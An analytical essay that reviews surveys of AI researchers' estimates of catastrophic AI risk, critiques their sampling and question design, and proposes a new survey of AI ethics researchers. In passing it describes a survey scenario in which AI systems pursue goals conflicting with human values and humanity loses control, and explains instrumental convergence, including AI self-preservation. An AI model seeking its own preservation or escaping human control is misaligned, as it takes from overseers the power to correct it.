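Surveys of the wider AI field suggest that many people see a substantial chance of catastrophe but work on something else. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 authors from six leading AI publication venues about the chance that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents gave at least 5 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and the median answer to one version of the question was 10 percent. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Presumably almost none of them worked on preventing a catastrophe.

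In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they report that only about 3 percent named existential risk, and they present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. But the question measures what people rank first, so a low share doesn't show that researchers think a harm is improbable. Only 4.5 percent named bias, for example, which doesn't mean the rest think biased software is unlikely. A respondent could give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about criminals using AI, the kind of concern that came up most often.

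The two surveys sampled overlapping populations less than a year apart. They are the best available evidence that many people can combine a low ranking with a fairly high credence, though the evidence would be stronger if the same people had answered both questions.

Differences between those who answered and those who didn't may also have skewed the results. AI Impacts heard back from 15 percent of the people it contacted, and O'Donovan and colleagues sent 99,516 invitations and got 4,260 usable responses. Some researchers object to being asked about extinction at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe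 in AI doom. AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end.

The median answer of 5 percent is harder to interpret. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may write "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might have written 0.1 percent if the form had suggested smaller numbers. The median is decent evidence that most respondents didn't dismiss the risk, but much weaker evidence that they thought it as likely as one in twenty.

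Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind such answers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Because these shares add up to 120 percent, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone in AI ethics could easily hold both views too, and would then fit neither the stereotype of a dismissive critic nor that of a worried colleague busy with other work.

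Safety researchers were much less likely than others to call the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all nine of the safety group's averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers rated the statements.

Field also suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to read about it.

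None of these surveys reports what AI ethics researchers believe. Field divided his sample into academia, industry, AI safety and "other", and he didn't ask for a probability, although his paper's title suggests he did. AI Impacts asked for one, but the six venues it drew from didn't include FAccT or AIES. O'Donovan's sample included some social scientists who study AI, but the published results don't separate them from the engineers.

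### The closest thing to a survey of AI ethics

One recent survey groups researchers by type of work in roughly the way this question requires. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields about the use of human subjects in research for *Studying People to Study AI*. By main area, 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 normative, meaning philosophers and other theorists. The sociotechnical category covers empirical work on AI ethics and fairness, but also psychology, human-computer interaction and other social science.

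The respondents read four scenarios and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5, with risk defined as "likelihood x severity of harm to humans". In one scenario, AI systems develop goals that conflict with human values, and humanity loses control of its future or even dies out. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of this scenario or of the risk from biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring.

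This result is some evidence against the idea that ethics researchers as a group dismiss catastrophe. It is hard to conclude much more from it, because the question concerned probability multiplied by severity. Extinction is about as severe as a harm can be, so someone who thinks it very unlikely could still give it a high rating. Real differences could also go undetected because the groups were small. A rough calculation suggests that comparing 26 people with 32 would reliably detect only a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

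The respondents are also probably unusually open to both kinds of concern. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two fields together. Someone who regards existential risk as fiction had little reason to attend. Of the 93 respondents, 77 said they belonged to more than one research area, so the sample is not typical of specialists.

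In one of their 17 interviews, a doctoral student described a supervisor who wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve artificial general intelligence. The student planned to include topics the student considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research, so its title would probably reflect the supervisor's priorities rather than the student's.

The survey also shows that researchers can measure a division-of-labor motive directly. Bo and colleagues asked what had kept people from doing studies with human subjects, and one possible answer was that they preferred to leave such studies to other disciplines. That answer averaged 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, half the score for lack of time. The same kind of question would work for asking what keeps researchers from studying catastrophic risk.

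No good survey of AI ethics researchers' beliefs about catastrophe seems to exist. Bristow and colleagues' claim that this community considers the probability of out-of-control AI negligible is therefore an informed impression, as is any claim that most of its members privately worry about it.

### A survey that would settle it

Such a survey would be fairly easy to run. Roytburg and Miller's data include 7,264 authors whose papers matched only ethics keywords. If 15 percent of them replied, as in the AI Impacts survey, the survey would get about 1,090 responses, enough to estimate any share to within three percentage points if those who reply are representative. Paying each respondent $50, roughly what AI Impacts pays, would cost about $55,000. Surveying regulators and advocacy groups would require separate lists, because many of their staff never publish at conferences.

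To keep skeptics from dropping out, the invitation shouldn't mention extinction, and the survey should ask about fraud, biased decisions and catastrophe in the same format. It would then need three main questions about catastrophe.

The first would ask how likely respondents think a precise event is, such as AI killing a billion people or permanently ending human control before 2075. Respondents could give a range or decline to give a number, so people who reject the method wouldn't have to state a probability. To catch careless answers of 5 percent, it could also ask whether the event is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full deck (just under 2 percent).

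Next, respondents would say whether enough competent people with enough authority are already working on the risk, and name some of them. The names would help distinguish respondents who have looked into it from those who assume somebody must be in charge. Respondents would then say whether the coverage would still be adequate if the probability were 10 percent.

The last question would ask what topic respondents would choose to work on if a funder guaranteed their salary for ten years, paid for any retraining and brought along a group of colleagues. Because a regulator's staff can't choose their own topics, the survey would instead ask them what they would do if a legislature widened their mandate.

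The combination of answers matters more than any one of them:

| Credence in catastrophe | View of others' coverage | With a free choice | Likeliest reason for her present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Adequate | Stays | She relies on other people to handle it |
| High | Inadequate | Moves | Her mandate, skills or funding hold her back |
| High | Inadequate | Stays | Her values, her talents or doubts about safety work |
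| Low | Either | Stays | Low credence, perhaps along with other reasons |

People in the first two rows fit the defense well, and their share of the sample would be a reasonable estimate of how many people it describes. Some people in the third row would also fit it, if they would stay because they think they could never be as good at safety work. Asking why they would stay could identify them.

The fourth row is the hardest to interpret, because someone with a low credence may also have a restrictive mandate. The survey could include a question about what such a respondent would do if she became convinced that the probability was 20 percent. If she would carry on as before, her low credence doesn't explain why she stays in her field.

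People are not very good at predicting what they would do, so it would help to repeat the survey every year and, with respondents' consent, compare their answers with their later publications. Some respondents will raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe as AI improves. If those whose estimates rose from 1 to 10 percent changed topics no more often than similar colleagues whose estimates stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that beliefs about catastrophe have little influence on what AI ethics researchers work on.
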